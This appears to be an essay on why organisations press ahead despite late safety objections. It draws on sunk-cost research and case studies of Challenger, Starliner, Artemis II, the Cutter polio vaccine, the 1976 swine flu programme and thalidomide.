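Another explanation comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each extra dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose, for simple arithmetic, that a gain or loss feels as strong as the square root of its size in millions of dollars. A manager is offered an even chance of winning or losing $9 million. If he starts from zero, the outcomes feel like +3 and −3, so he has no reason to gamble.

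Now suppose he has already lost $9 million on the project and still measures gains and losses from where he began. If he turns the gamble down, he keeps that loss, which feels like −3. If he takes it, he either gets back to zero or ends up $18 million down, which feels like −4.2. The gamble averages −2.1, which is better than −3, so he takes it. Arkes and Blumer cite a racetrack finding that fits this pattern. Bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when many people are behind and want to get back to even.

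People in a go/no-go meeting can see cancelling as a certain loss and launching as a chance to avoid it. In Conlon and Garland's experiments, however, the amount lost hardly mattered, which suggests that this framing is not the main cause of escalation.

Arkes and Blumer thought that prospect theory described the behaviour without explaining why people find sure losses so unpleasant. They suggested that people hate to appear wasteful. In one of their stories, the owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 when a bankrupt competitor offers him a superior printing press for $10,000. If the $200,000 had been spent on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the press, but only 43 of 81 did if it had been spent on a new press, even though the offer was the same proportional improvement on the company's existing press. Buying it would have made the first press look like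 a waste. Zhu and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, repeated three of Arkes's later studies of this idea and got the original result in two.

Conlon and Garland favour a simpler explanation. A project begins with the aim of making a profit, but as it nears completion, finishing becomes an aim in itself, and people generally try harder the closer they are to a goal. This fits their results better than the other explanations, because neither the amount spent nor who was responsible made much difference. It also fits a case they mention from Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver. The organisers went ahead with a great deal, but scrapped some buildings they had not started because these clearly could not be ready for the opening.

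If Conlon and Garland are right, the pressure to continue should be strongest at a go/no-go decision, when only the launch remains. It should affect decisions about cheap products as well as expensive ones, and a newcomer to the board as well as the person who started the project. Telling managers to ignore past spending would then do little good, because that spending isn't their reason for continuing.

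### From failing projects to safety objections

None of these experiments measured how people respond to a safety warning. A direct test would give two groups the same fault report, but tell one that the product was finished and the other that it was half built. The cost of finishing, the cost of delay and the likely harm would have to be the same for both. Without such a test, one has to judge how far the existing results apply to safety warnings.

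People seem keener to continue a project when it is nearly finished, whether or not it is in trouble. This matters for late safety objections because they often concern products that managers expect to sell well, while most experiments concern products that are likely to fail in the market. In Conlon and Garland's first experiment, half the students read that the competing product was more expensive and harder to use than their own. They were much keener to continue than the students who faced a better rival (77% against 54%), but how close the project was to completion had about the same effect on both groups.

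The kind of bad news probably matters more. Conlon and Garland point to earlier studies in which people withdrew, particularly when the bad news came from inside the project or strongly suggested poor returns. In a 1990 study of oil exploration by Garland, Sandefur and Rogers, which Meyer also cites, people became less willing to invest as their costs rose. Each dry well added to the cost but was also evidence that there was no oil. Managers might react the same way to a heater switch that stuck in every test, but two failures in sixty tests would leave them more hopeful.

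People might also see a danger as smaller when a project is nearly complete. In Conlon and Garland's first experiment, students rated a competitor's threat to the project at 67 out of 100 when the project was 10% complete and 58 when it was 90% complete, though they all had the same kinds of information about the competitor. If managers discounted a fault in the same way, they could underestimate the risk while believing they had judged it fairly. But the threat in the experiment was commercial, and the difference was small and not significant in the second experiment.

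A larger gap is that these experiments seldom test cases where continuing with a project harms other people. In *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020) wrote that they knew of no earlier study in which honouring a sunk cost explicitly harmed others. They gave 130 people recruited online a series of everyday stories. In one, a babysitter takes a niece and nephew to a film, using either $50 tickets or free vouchers. After five minutes, the film either proves boring or terrifies one of the children.

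Having paid made people more likely to continue when nobody came to harm, but had no significant effect when somebody did. Harm also made people much less willing to continue. A second experiment with another 130 people again found that harm reduced willingness to continue, but it did not reliably weaken the effect of the payment. The third experiment repeated the first with a different statistical method and supported the original finding.

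This is encouraging because it suggests that people can ignore money already spent when they see that continuing will hurt someone. But in these stories the harm is certain and the victim is in the next seat, whereas the customers at risk of a heater fire are strangers, most of whom will never have one. Walking out of a cinema is also much easier than holding back 40,000 heaters. And the stories varied the money spent, not how close anyone was to finishing, so they don't show whether harm would weaken the completion effect.

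In almost all these experiments, the researcher also gives the bad news directly to the person who decides, who has no reason to doubt it. In a company, somebody has to pass the news on, and escalation may affect that person too. Hamzagic and colleagues cite research that links greater escalation with failing to report environmental safety violations and with hiding information that would undermine a venture. Meyer cites a 2011 argument by Jensen and colleagues that people conceal more bad news as a project approaches completion. If so, managers who would stop a launch if they knew of a problem may never hear about it.

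## What does a close launch date do to engineers' objections in spaceflight?

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The evening before, engineers at the company that made its boosters had recommended against launching, and their own managers had overruled them. The presidential commission on the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, questioned people on both sides of the argument. Readers can follow the engineers' objection almost hour by hour in its 1986 report.

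### The case against launching Challenger

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments in Utah, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. If hot gas got past the primary ring, the secondary ring was supposed to stop it. Engineers examining boosters recovered from the sea after earlier flights had several times found rings that the gas had eroded, or soot that had blown past them. Since December 1982 NASA had classed the joint as a part with no back-up, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Yet nobody mentioned the problem in the paperwork for Challenger's readiness reviews.

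On 27 January NASA called off a launch attempt because of crosswinds and planned to try again at 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at that hour. On the coldest earlier launch, a year before, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, heard the forecast and called a meeting of engineers at about 2:30 p.m. Florida time. At 5:45, in the first telephone conference, Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon.

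Two managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, interpreted that call differently. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and suggested warning more senior officials. Stanley Reinartz, his superior, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to tell the managers of the shuttle programme.

The main conference began at about 8:45 p.m. and connected Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained why cold mattered. When a booster ignites, the joint flexes, and the primary ring must move into place to seal it. Boisjoly was fairly confident that the seal would work if this happened within the first 170 milliseconds, but much less confident after that. Cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease around it, so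 the ring would move more slowly. By the time gas got past it, the secondary ring might no longer be able to seal either.

Boisjoly's best evidence came from the launch at 53°F. Engineers had found jet-black grease between the rings of both boosters, in one case over an arc of 110 degrees, which meant a lot of hot gas had got past the primary ring. Someone on the call objected that soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the damage on the colder flight was much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how quickly rubber springs back when cold.

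Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran its booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

### How Thiokol changed its answer

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, argued that the new data did not change the accepted case for flying, that at least one ring would seal. He also objected to Thiokol proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He said the shuttle might not fly until April with that limit.

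Mulloy had a point that the limit would have been a serious burden on a programme with a tight winter schedule. But NASA could have postponed this one launch without adopting a rule for all the others. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, notes that a second launch window was available in the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. That was still colder than Thiokol wanted, but much warmer than the morning. At 5:45, Thiokol itself had suggested waiting until the afternoon. Three hours later its proposal had become a fixed limit, which was much easier to argue against.

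Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol's people left the line for about thirty minutes. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he wasn't getting through to them.

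Mason recalled that the discussion turned to tests in which O-rings had still sealed after engineers made cuts an eighth of an inch deep in them. The managers concluded from this that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far, and that the secondary ring would hold if the primary failed. But Boisjoly was worried about how fast a cold ring would move, which these damage tests did not measure.

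Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and he and three other managers agreed to recommend the launch. They had received no new data since their first recommendation. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out their reasons, and Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line had comments. Nobody spoke up, so the people in Alabama and Florida did not learn that engineers in Utah were still opposed.

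Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, had been arguing with NASA's managers there during the break. He doubted that every part of the booster was fit to fly even at 40°F (4°C). He told them he wouldn't want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved the launch. After the conference he also gave them ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships would recover the boosters as reasons to wait.

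Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the shuttle programme, at about 11:30 p.m. They discussed the seas and the ice, and he heard that NASA might lose some parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings or tell him that Thiokol's engineers thought the boosters might fail. Mulloy testified that he considered the O-rings a matter for managers at his own level, and that they had settled it. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told the director of Marshall, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that they had resolved it.

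Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas, the director of Kennedy and NASA's head of space flight all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection before the launch. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known about the temperature limit.

### Proving that a rocket is unsafe

Lund attributed his change of mind to a change in what Marshall expected Thiokol to prove. In the past, Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its claim that the boosters were ready. Lund told the Commission that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He and his colleagues looked for proof that the boosters would fail, and when they couldn't find it, they agreed to launch. He realized only days later that the burden of proof had been reversed.

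Nobody could have met that standard. Feynman, who sat on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five joints had held on the morning of the accident, so a proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong. Boisjoly could have shown at most that a failure was more likely than usual. That should have been enough to postpone the launch, because a short delay would have done far less harm than losing the shuttle and its crew.

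Hardy, by contrast, remembered the conference as much like other readiness discussions, with hard questions from all sides and anyone free to speak. His account and Lund's may both be accurate, because Marshall's managers had long attacked contractors' arguments, and until then those arguments had been in favour of flying. According to Vaughan, engineers had never before recommended against a launch on the evening before it. Demanding proof made flights safer when a contractor wanted to launch but less safe when one wanted to stop, so managers can reverse the burden of proof without deciding to.

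### Misconduct or routine?

The Commission called the decision to launch flawed. It criticised managers at Marshall for trying to deal with serious problems internally instead of reporting them, and concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". According to *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), the public came away from the report believing that managers under extreme schedule pressure had knowingly taken a chance and broken NASA's rules to launch on time.

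Vaughan started with the same view. She was looking for a case of misconduct in a large organisation not run for profit, and Challenger seemed ideal. Thirteen months in, she checked three of the most controversial apparent rule violations against NASA's own procedures and found that managers had followed the rules each time. She eventually concluded that the disaster was a mistake rather than misconduct.

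Her explanation is the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept what they first saw as a sign of danger. Engineers would find damage they had not predicted on a returned booster. They would analyse it, conclude that the joint could tolerate it, and record it as an acceptable risk. The next flight would succeed, and the damage they had accepted would become the standard for judging the next case. By the middle of 1985, gas was eroding O-rings on every flight, but this reassured the engineers because the erosion matched their predictions. The Thiokol engineers who objected in January 1986 had made these assessments themselves and recommended flying each time.

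The Commission gives a similar history of the joint, in which NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The disagreement is mostly about whether the managers knew they were doing something wrong.

After serious damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and Mulloy waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last. Members of the Commission took this to mean that he had ignored a ban on flying. Vaughan found that at NASA a constraint required an extra review before launch, and that a waiver was the signed record of an exception granted after that review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which shocked Feynman when he saw it on charts for the boosters, also appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle. NASA had adopted it before the first shuttle flight for dangers that remained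 after engineers had done all they could. This is good evidence that Mulloy wasn't hiding anything by signing waivers, but it doesn't show that the reviews were any good.

Vaughan also criticises the Commission for calling only the seven engineers who opposed the launch, out of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the conference. Boisjoly testified that nobody in the room in Utah had spoken in favour of launching, though he added that some colleagues later said they supported the decision. People who agreed with the managers may have kept quiet, or may have been in Alabama rather than Utah.

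Other facts suggest that the managers were not determined to launch no matter what. While Thiokol's people were off the line, the top decision-maker at Marshall was listing the people he would have to call to cancel the launch. NASA had already delayed this flight three times and the previous one seven times, and the engineers who objected to the Challenger launch had once caused a two-month delay over the boosters. Vaughan also discounts a rumour that NASA wanted the crew in orbit for a live link with President Reagan during his State of the Union address that evening, because NASA allowed no outside communication with a crew in its first 48 hours in space.

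Her claim that the managers followed every launch rule is harder to accept. Aldrich testified that the programme clearly required managers to report critical problems to him. Mulloy answered that the cold did not violate any launch criterion, so he had nothing to report. Both men may have been describing the same rule. If the manager of a part decides which of its problems are critical, he can obey the rule and still leave his superiors uninformed.

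Normalization also explains the years before the accident better than the half-hour in which Thiokol changed its answer. By then the engineers had stopped treating this danger as normal, and said so. Vaughan's explanation for the change is that everyone followed the usual rules, which required numbers and deference to senior people, in a situation where those rules did not work. The Commission's explanation is that Thiokol wanted to please NASA. This fits the timing, because NASA expressed its displeasure between the two recommendations, although Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Boisjoly disliked Vaughan's account for another reason, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

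### What the deadline did to the charts

Vaughan argues that schedule pressure affected everyone, including the objectors. Her 1997 account contains an example that tends to get overlooked in the argument over guilt.

Ground crews were due to start fuelling the shuttle at 12:30 a.m. If NASA cancelled the launch after that, the crews would have to drain the tank, which was slow and expensive. Thiokol's engineers knew this, and they set themselves a deadline of 8:15 p.m. to start the conference, without any instruction from NASA. To meet it, they divided up the charts, and nobody looked over the full set before it went out. Some people were writing the recommendation before they had seen the data.

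The charts contradicted each other. Thiokol proposed a limit of 53°F, but its charts included the soot from the launch at 75°F and test results suggesting that O-rings would work at 30°F. Some of the charts came from earlier presentations in which Thiokol had used the same data to argue for launching. According to Vaughan, all but two of the engineers later agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince managers.

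The close launch date had weakened the engineers' objection before anyone at NASA heard it. They had perhaps six hours to prepare a case that depended on data they had failed to get in three months. Even unbiased managers might have found it unconvincing. The managers could also have treated the confusion as a reason to wait, since a weak argument against launching doesn't show that the rocket is safe. But they would have needed a rule that doubt on the eve of a launch counts against launching.

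### Starliner's long countdown

Thiokol's engineers worked against one deadline, while people working on Boeing's Starliner faced more than thirty, and the next launch date was usually less than six months away.

Besides fatigue, NASA's investigators reported that being constantly close to launch "dictated a restrictive risk reduction initiative" (quoted in SpaceQ, 2026). They do not explain how in that passage. One possible explanation is that if the scheduled launch is always less than six months away, there is never time for a repair that takes a year, even if the launch then slips by a year. A team could spend five years choosing small fixes that each make sense for the scheduled date, and never start the large one.

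The thrusters may be a case of this. On the first uncrewed flight, in 2019, an error in the capsule's clock made it overuse its thrusters, and ten failed, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). Three more failed on the second uncrewed flight in 2022. NASA still accepted the risk for the crewed flight, although the doubts about heat were unresolved. Much as in Vaughan's account of the O-rings, a fault appeared, the capsule landed anyway, and people planned the next flight assuming they could tolerate the fault.

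Another defect was in the system that slows the capsule for its return to Earth. NASA required the system to keep working after any two failures, and it could not. SpaceQ reports that this flaw had been in the design since early development, but that nobody identified it until preparations for the crewed launch.

Witnesses told the investigators that many people believed managers in NASA's commercial crew programme "could only succeed if Starliner launched". This resembles Kanodia and colleagues' model, where an unbiased manager continues because stopping would damage his reputation. The completion effect may have added to the pressure to launch, since the capsule was always nearly ready, but nobody has tested that.

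NASA made it harder for itself to judge Boeing's dates. NASA OIG's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* found that the agency was overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience, and so accepted unrealistic schedules for launches and flight tests. NASA also didn't use its limited right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator training.

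The Space Review reports that the investigators listed three root causes: NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, Boeing's inadequate engineering of the system as a whole, and a programme culture in which people wanted two successful providers. Schedule pressure was not on the list, and it seems to have made these problems worse rather than started them. The interviews also took place after the flight had gone wrong, so Vaughan's complaint about the Rogers Commission, that people who know the outcome look for the bad decisions that led to it, could apply here too. The unresolved thruster tests are firmer evidence than the memories of pressure because the tests were on record before the launch.

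### The argument over bringing the crew home

Five of Starliner's 28 thrusters failed as it approached the International Space Station on 6 June 2024. The crew and controllers recovered four of them, and the capsule docked. NASA then had no launch date to meet, but it had to decide whether Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams should return in the same capsule. The two astronauts had expected to stay for eight to 14 days.

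The debate lasted all summer while engineers fired the thrusters in orbit and tested others on the ground in New Mexico. According to The Space Review, managers published no agendas for their meetings, so people went to every one in case it settled the crew's return. Technical teams complained that they didn't have enough time between meetings to study the data.

Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Lund and Boisjoly made the same complaint in 1986, as did the Columbia investigators in 2003, although here it was some participants' perception rather than a general finding. The investigators described the crew's safety as the main subject of discussion throughout. But some people outside Boeing and the commercial crew programme said it was less central than it might have been, according to Scientific American's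 *NASA says a litany of failures led to 2024 Boeing Starliner astronaut stranding*.

This time the objectors won, probably because NASA had another vehicle and the crew could wait safely on the station. Starliner returned empty in September 2024, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX Dragon capsule the following March. Waiting turned a trip of about a week into one of nine months and embarrassed Boeing, but it put nobody in immediate danger, so the harm from delay was small compared with the possible loss. The objectors also had an easier case to make, because they only had to prove that Dragon was a safer way home, not that Starliner would fail.

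An easy alternative can't fully explain the different outcomes, because NASA could have launched Challenger in the afternoon. The Starliner engineers also had three months instead of one evening, so they could run a test when somebody asked for data. Senior officials knew about the Starliner dispute, whereas in 1986 nobody told them about the engineers' advice.

On the way down, a thruster on the crew module failed. One more failure in the same direction of control would have killed anyone on board. This does not prove that the objectors were right, because the failed thruster was in a different part of the capsule from the ones they had been arguing about, and investigators think corrosion caused the failure. The capsule landed safely, so the astronauts would have survived the trip. Leaving them on the station was still sensible, because NASA could not have known that beforehand.

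### Later verdicts and Boeing's reply

Early in 2025 NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, praised the agency's handling of the flight. By December it was more critical. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said that NASA should have declared a mishap or a close call soon after the capsule docked, because that would have made it much clearer who was to decide about the crew's return. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap, according to NASA OIG. An observer who looked only at the result in early 2025 would have seen a cautious decision and two safe astronauts, but not the shouting that people described in the interviews.

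Boeing did not dispute the investigators' findings. It said in a statement that it had made "substantial progress" on the technical problems and "driven significant cultural changes" since the flight, and it called the safety of missions and crews its highest priority. NASASpaceflight noted that the statement did not address the criticism of leadership. Payload reported that Boeing's own investigation also found problems that were unknown or unresolved before the crewed launch.

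When he published the report in February 2026, Isaacman said he didn't want to repeat the past by setting "endless target launch dates". NASA was then planning an uncrewed flight for April. It now plans to launch that flight in December 2026 or January 2027, and to fly a crew again in 2028, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). NASA has also said it is uncertain when it will certify the capsule to carry people, Wall (2026) reports in *Boeing's Starliner won't launch astronauts until 2028*.

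Emily B (2026) reports in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that the uncrewed capsule is fully assembled and the latest launch target is January. Heat had turned some of the thrusters' oxidiser to vapour before it could burn, and had made poorly held valve seals swell and block the flow. Boeing has added thermal barriers, parts that carry heat away, and software that fires the thrusters less often. In ground tests the new design ran about 100°F (56°C) cooler. Boeing will also redesign the valve, but won't finish until after the uncrewed flight. This sort of repair would hardly have fitted into the old schedule.

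New deadlines are approaching, however. NASA plans to operate the station only through 2030. Only six of the Atlas V rockets that launch Starliner remain, and some of their parts have a limited life. Flying without a crew lets NASA learn about the thrusters without risking anyone, but when it decides whether to put people on board in 2028, the station will have only two or three years of planned operation left.

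### Artemis II's heat shield

NASA faced another late objection before Artemis II, its first crewed flight around the Moon since 1972. After the Orion capsule returned from an uncrewed flight in 2022, engineers found that charred material had unexpectedly broken away from its heat shield in many places. NASA had already fitted a similar shield to the next capsule, and replacing it would have caused a long delay. After an investigation and an independent review, NASA decided in December 2024 to keep the shield and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere.

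Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat shields, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the fault well enough to fly people. In January 2026 NASA's new head, Isaacman, invited critics to a meeting to question the engineers and see their data. He then backed the decision to fly, though Camarda remained opposed. The objection therefore reached the top of the agency weeks before the planned launch, while Thiokol's never reached the top at all.

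The four astronauts returned safely in April 2026. Their return showed that the shield could survive the new path, but one flight is weak evidence of how large the risk was.

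## What happens when medicines are made before they are approved?

Unlike NASA, which decides for itself whether to launch, a company with a new medicine has to wait for a government agency's approval. A cautious company would get that approval before equipping a factory and starting production. With at-risk production, the company does this work during the trials and the agency's review, so patients can have the medicine within days of approval.

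Suppose making the first stock of a vaccine takes four months and costs $500 million, and the vaccine has a 40% chance of passing its trial. Early production then wastes $300 million on average and brings the vaccine forward by an average of 1.6 months. If the vaccine would prevent 1,000 deaths a month, each life saved costs about $190,000, far less than the several million dollars that American public agencies often accept. A company can't collect most of that benefit, which is why governments and charities often pay for early production in an emergency.

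This sum leaves out any effect that a full warehouse might have on the people who judge the trial.

### Polio vaccine, 1955

Manufacturers made Jonas Salk's polio vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. If any virus survived, an injection could cause the disease. In 1954 a charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, organised a trial of the vaccine involving more than 1.8 million children. According to *Polio, Politics, Publicity, and Duplicity* (Brandt, 1978), the foundation told the public that the trial would test only whether the vaccine worked, because its safety was already certain.

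In March 1954 William Workman, who ran the government laboratory that controlled vaccines, recommended postponing the trial because an occasional lot that passed the safety tests "may actually contain living virus". The government had no legal power to stop the trial, and the Foundation went ahead. But the Foundation agreed that a company had to make eleven safe lots in a row before anyone could use its vaccine. The manufacturer's, Salk's and Workman's laboratories also each tested the vaccine for the trial. A health official predicted that the government would need months to consider licences for general sale, while "the public would want action in hours".

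In August 1954, eight months before the results, the Foundation ordered up to 27 million cubic centimetres of vaccine, enough to give nine million children three injections each. It wanted to keep the manufacturers in production, according to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955). The manufacturers were still willing to discard stock at this stage, and threw away several million doses when they found that a preservative was weakening the vaccine.

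Bernice Eddy tested vaccines in Workman's laboratory. According to Infinite Women's short biography, *Bernice Eddy*, three of six samples from Cutter Laboratories paralysed her monkeys that same August, and she told Workman. The Public Health Service's summary of its testing does not mention this. It records that the laboratory tested six production lots in monkeys before licensing and found no live virus. Both accounts can be true if Eddy's samples came from other lots. But the six lots came from five manufacturers, so at most two were Cutter's, and clean results from those two would have been weak grounds for dismissing what Eddy found.

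On 12 April 1955 the scientist in charge of evaluating the trial announced that the polio vaccine worked. The government licensed six manufacturers that afternoon, after a panel of consultants unanimously agreed. Workman's laboratory released thirteen lots that day and the next, including four of Cutter's, because the manufacturers had been sending in samples and paperwork since January. By 27 April it had released 40 lots, most of them based on the manufacturers' own records. It had finished its own tissue-culture tests for live virus on only about half.

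Reports of paralysed children reached Washington on 25 and 26 April. Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April, and the government suspended the whole programme on 7 May. By late May the Public Health Service had counted 59 cases of paralysis among about 409,000 people injected with Cutter's vaccine. In most cases with full records, paralysis had begun in the injected limb.

The virus also spread to people who had not received the vaccine. *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare* describes an investigation of 260 cases, of which 94 were in people who had received Cutter's vaccine, 126 in their families and 40 in other contacts. Most poliovirus infections cause no paralysis, so the total number of infections was far higher. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* attributes 220,000 infections, 164 cases of paralysis and ten deaths to the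 Cutter incident.

### How live virus passed the tests

Treanor (2006) notes in *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's history of the affair, that the manufacturers did not completely understand how formaldehyde killed the virus. They expected the process to make the vaccine safe, but quite often found live virus after the treatment should have killed it all. Safety therefore depended on testing a sample of each lot.

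Suppose a 100-litre lot contains one live virus particle per litre, and a laboratory tests half a litre. The sample has a 61% chance of containing no live virus, in which case the lot passes. The rest of the lot, about 100,000 doses, would contain about 100 live particles. The test could look reliable for years because it would almost certainly catch an accident that left thousands of live particles in every litre.

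About four in ten lots made with this process would fail, and those failures would reveal the problem. The rule for the 1954 trial required eleven passing lots in a row, and a company using this process would have had less than a 1 in 200 chance of meeting it. But in 1955, manufacturers sent the government records only for the lots they wanted to sell. Officials did not see the failed lots, so they could not tell whether a process was reliable or the lots they saw had passed by chance.

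Surgeon General Leonard Scheele said investigators had found no evidence that Cutter had deliberately cut corners, according to Time's *Cutter Verdict*. The investigators also blamed weaknesses in the government's safety tests.

The public would have demanded a quick licence even if no vaccine had been made in advance. But manufacturers would then have spent months making it, and officials would have had time to learn how often lots failed. Early production removed those months, and nobody added a testing period to replace them.

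### Swine flu, 1976

In early 1976 a strain of swine flu infected up to 500 recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and killed one. The virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs, and to have a vaccine by autumn they had to order the eggs within weeks. The next health secretary asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out how the government had responded. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) is their account, based on documents and interviews with the participants.

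David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), wrote the memo that went to the White House. He called the situation "go or no go" and asked for a single decision to make the vaccine, plan its distribution and give it to everyone. Only production had to start within two weeks. Injections could not begin until the summer, so the decision to give them could have waited. Paul O'Neill, a senior budget official, remembered thinking, "So why decide twice?" On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate every American.

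Russell Alexander, a professor of public health on the CDC's advisory committee, wanted to make the vaccine and store it until there was another outbreak. He thought doctors should be reluctant to inject foreign material into 200 million people. Sencer's staff objected to stockpiling because the vaccine took two weeks to protect people, and air travel could spread the flu across the country in the meantime. The CDC estimated that a pandemic would become widespread in less than two months, while most vaccination programmes would take two or three.

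Neustadt and Fineberg found weaknesses in the staff's case against stockpiling. The staff assumed that emergency clinics would close on Sundays, and they did not consider training volunteers in advance and calling them up like army reservists. One state's health commissioner thought he could vaccinate everyone within reach in six weeks. But even a fast campaign would have started after people began falling ill, so stockpiling carried a risk.

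Officials also worried about blame. Before the memo went out, a senior colleague warned Sencer that if there were deaths, people would say "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator". Producing the vaccine made it possible to wait before using it, but also made waiting harder to defend, because officials could then be accused of withholding it.

By late June there had been no further outbreaks. Albert Sabin, the inventor of another polio vaccine, had supported Ford's programme in March but now argued for a stockpile. State officials replied that their plans had gone too far to change and that the programme would not easily regain its momentum. Their reply helped persuade Reuel Stallones, a committee member who had been impressed by Alexander's arguments. The clinics' readiness had become a reason to vaccinate people, although it did not affect whether the flu would come.

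The production plan had also influenced the research. In March several scientists asked for a trial of two doses in children. The organisers tested only a single dose, because the programme assumed one dose per person. In the trials, single doses either gave children unpleasant reactions or failed to protect them. A second set of trials confirmed in November that children needed two doses of the gentler vaccine, but by then there was enough for only one child in twelve.

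People who objected after Ford's announcement got little sympathy. When Martin Goldfield, a New Jersey health official, criticised the programme on television, a senior colleague agreed with much of what he said but told him, "Now is the time to close ranks."

### Alexander's question

At the committee's meeting on 10 March, Alexander asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead. He wanted that point defined in terms of both the preparations and the spread of the disease. A New York Times reporter who was there recalled that nobody answered. Neustadt and Fineberg put his question more generally: what evidence, about which things and by when, would make us change course, and to what?

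Officials need a threshold for deciding whether the risk of a pandemic justifies vaccination. Suppose vaccinating everyone would prevent 10,000 deaths if a pandemic came, but side effects would kill 30 people whether or not it did. The programme would save lives on average if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.3%. If experts put that chance at 10% in March, officials should prepare to go ahead. If a summer without cases lowered it to 0.1%, they should keep the vaccine in storage. Officials could have agreed on the threshold in March, before they had scheduled any clinics, and specified which findings would show that the risk had fallen.

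Most committee members privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures at the meeting. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, were proud of refusing to give Ford a number. They told him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown. When Ford asked in July whether anything had changed, Cooper said no, because both statements were still true. Most specialists thought the odds were dropping week by week, but Cooper's answer did not reflect this because he and Sencer had never given Ford an estimate that could be lowered.

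By late July the manufacturers had 100 million doses in bulk. Vaccinations did not begin until 1 October, because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers and Congress had to pass a law making the government responsible for claims. Officials used the extra weeks to prepare and did not reconsider the programme.

In November doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal form of paralysis, in vaccinated people. The CDC's surveys suggested that vaccination raised the risk, and on 16 December the government suspended the programme, which had vaccinated more than 40 million people. Later studies put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000, or roughly 400 cases. Officials might well have accepted that risk during a pandemic, but that autumn they had found only one human case of swine flu with no direct link to pigs.

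The stock continued to limit officials' choices. In January 1977 another flu strain, A/Victoria, broke out in a Miami nursing home. Manufacturers had mixed their Victoria vaccine with the swine flu vaccine, so the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, could not release one without the other. On the advice of experts, he released the mixture while the cause of the paralysis was still uncertain.

### Thalidomide, 1960–61

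In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sleeping pill called Kevadon. It wanted to launch ten million tablets, according to KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019). The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, its newest reviewer, because her supervisors expected it to be "a very easy one", as she recalled in her autobiography, quoted in WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

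The rules favoured Merrell. If the FDA did nothing for 60 days, the company could start selling the drug. The burden of proof was on Kelsey, who could refuse the drug only by proving it was unsafe, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* The FDA still works to deadlines, but a drug is no longer approved automatically if the agency misses one.

Kelsey had no such proof, so she told Merrell that its application was incomplete. Each time the company sent more data, a new 60-day period began. She could keep the drug off the market for as long as Merrell's evidence was inadequate, without having to show that the drug was dangerous. In December 1960 Merrell's Joseph Murray pressed her for a meeting because the company was "anxious to market Kevadon" and needed to brief its salesmen.

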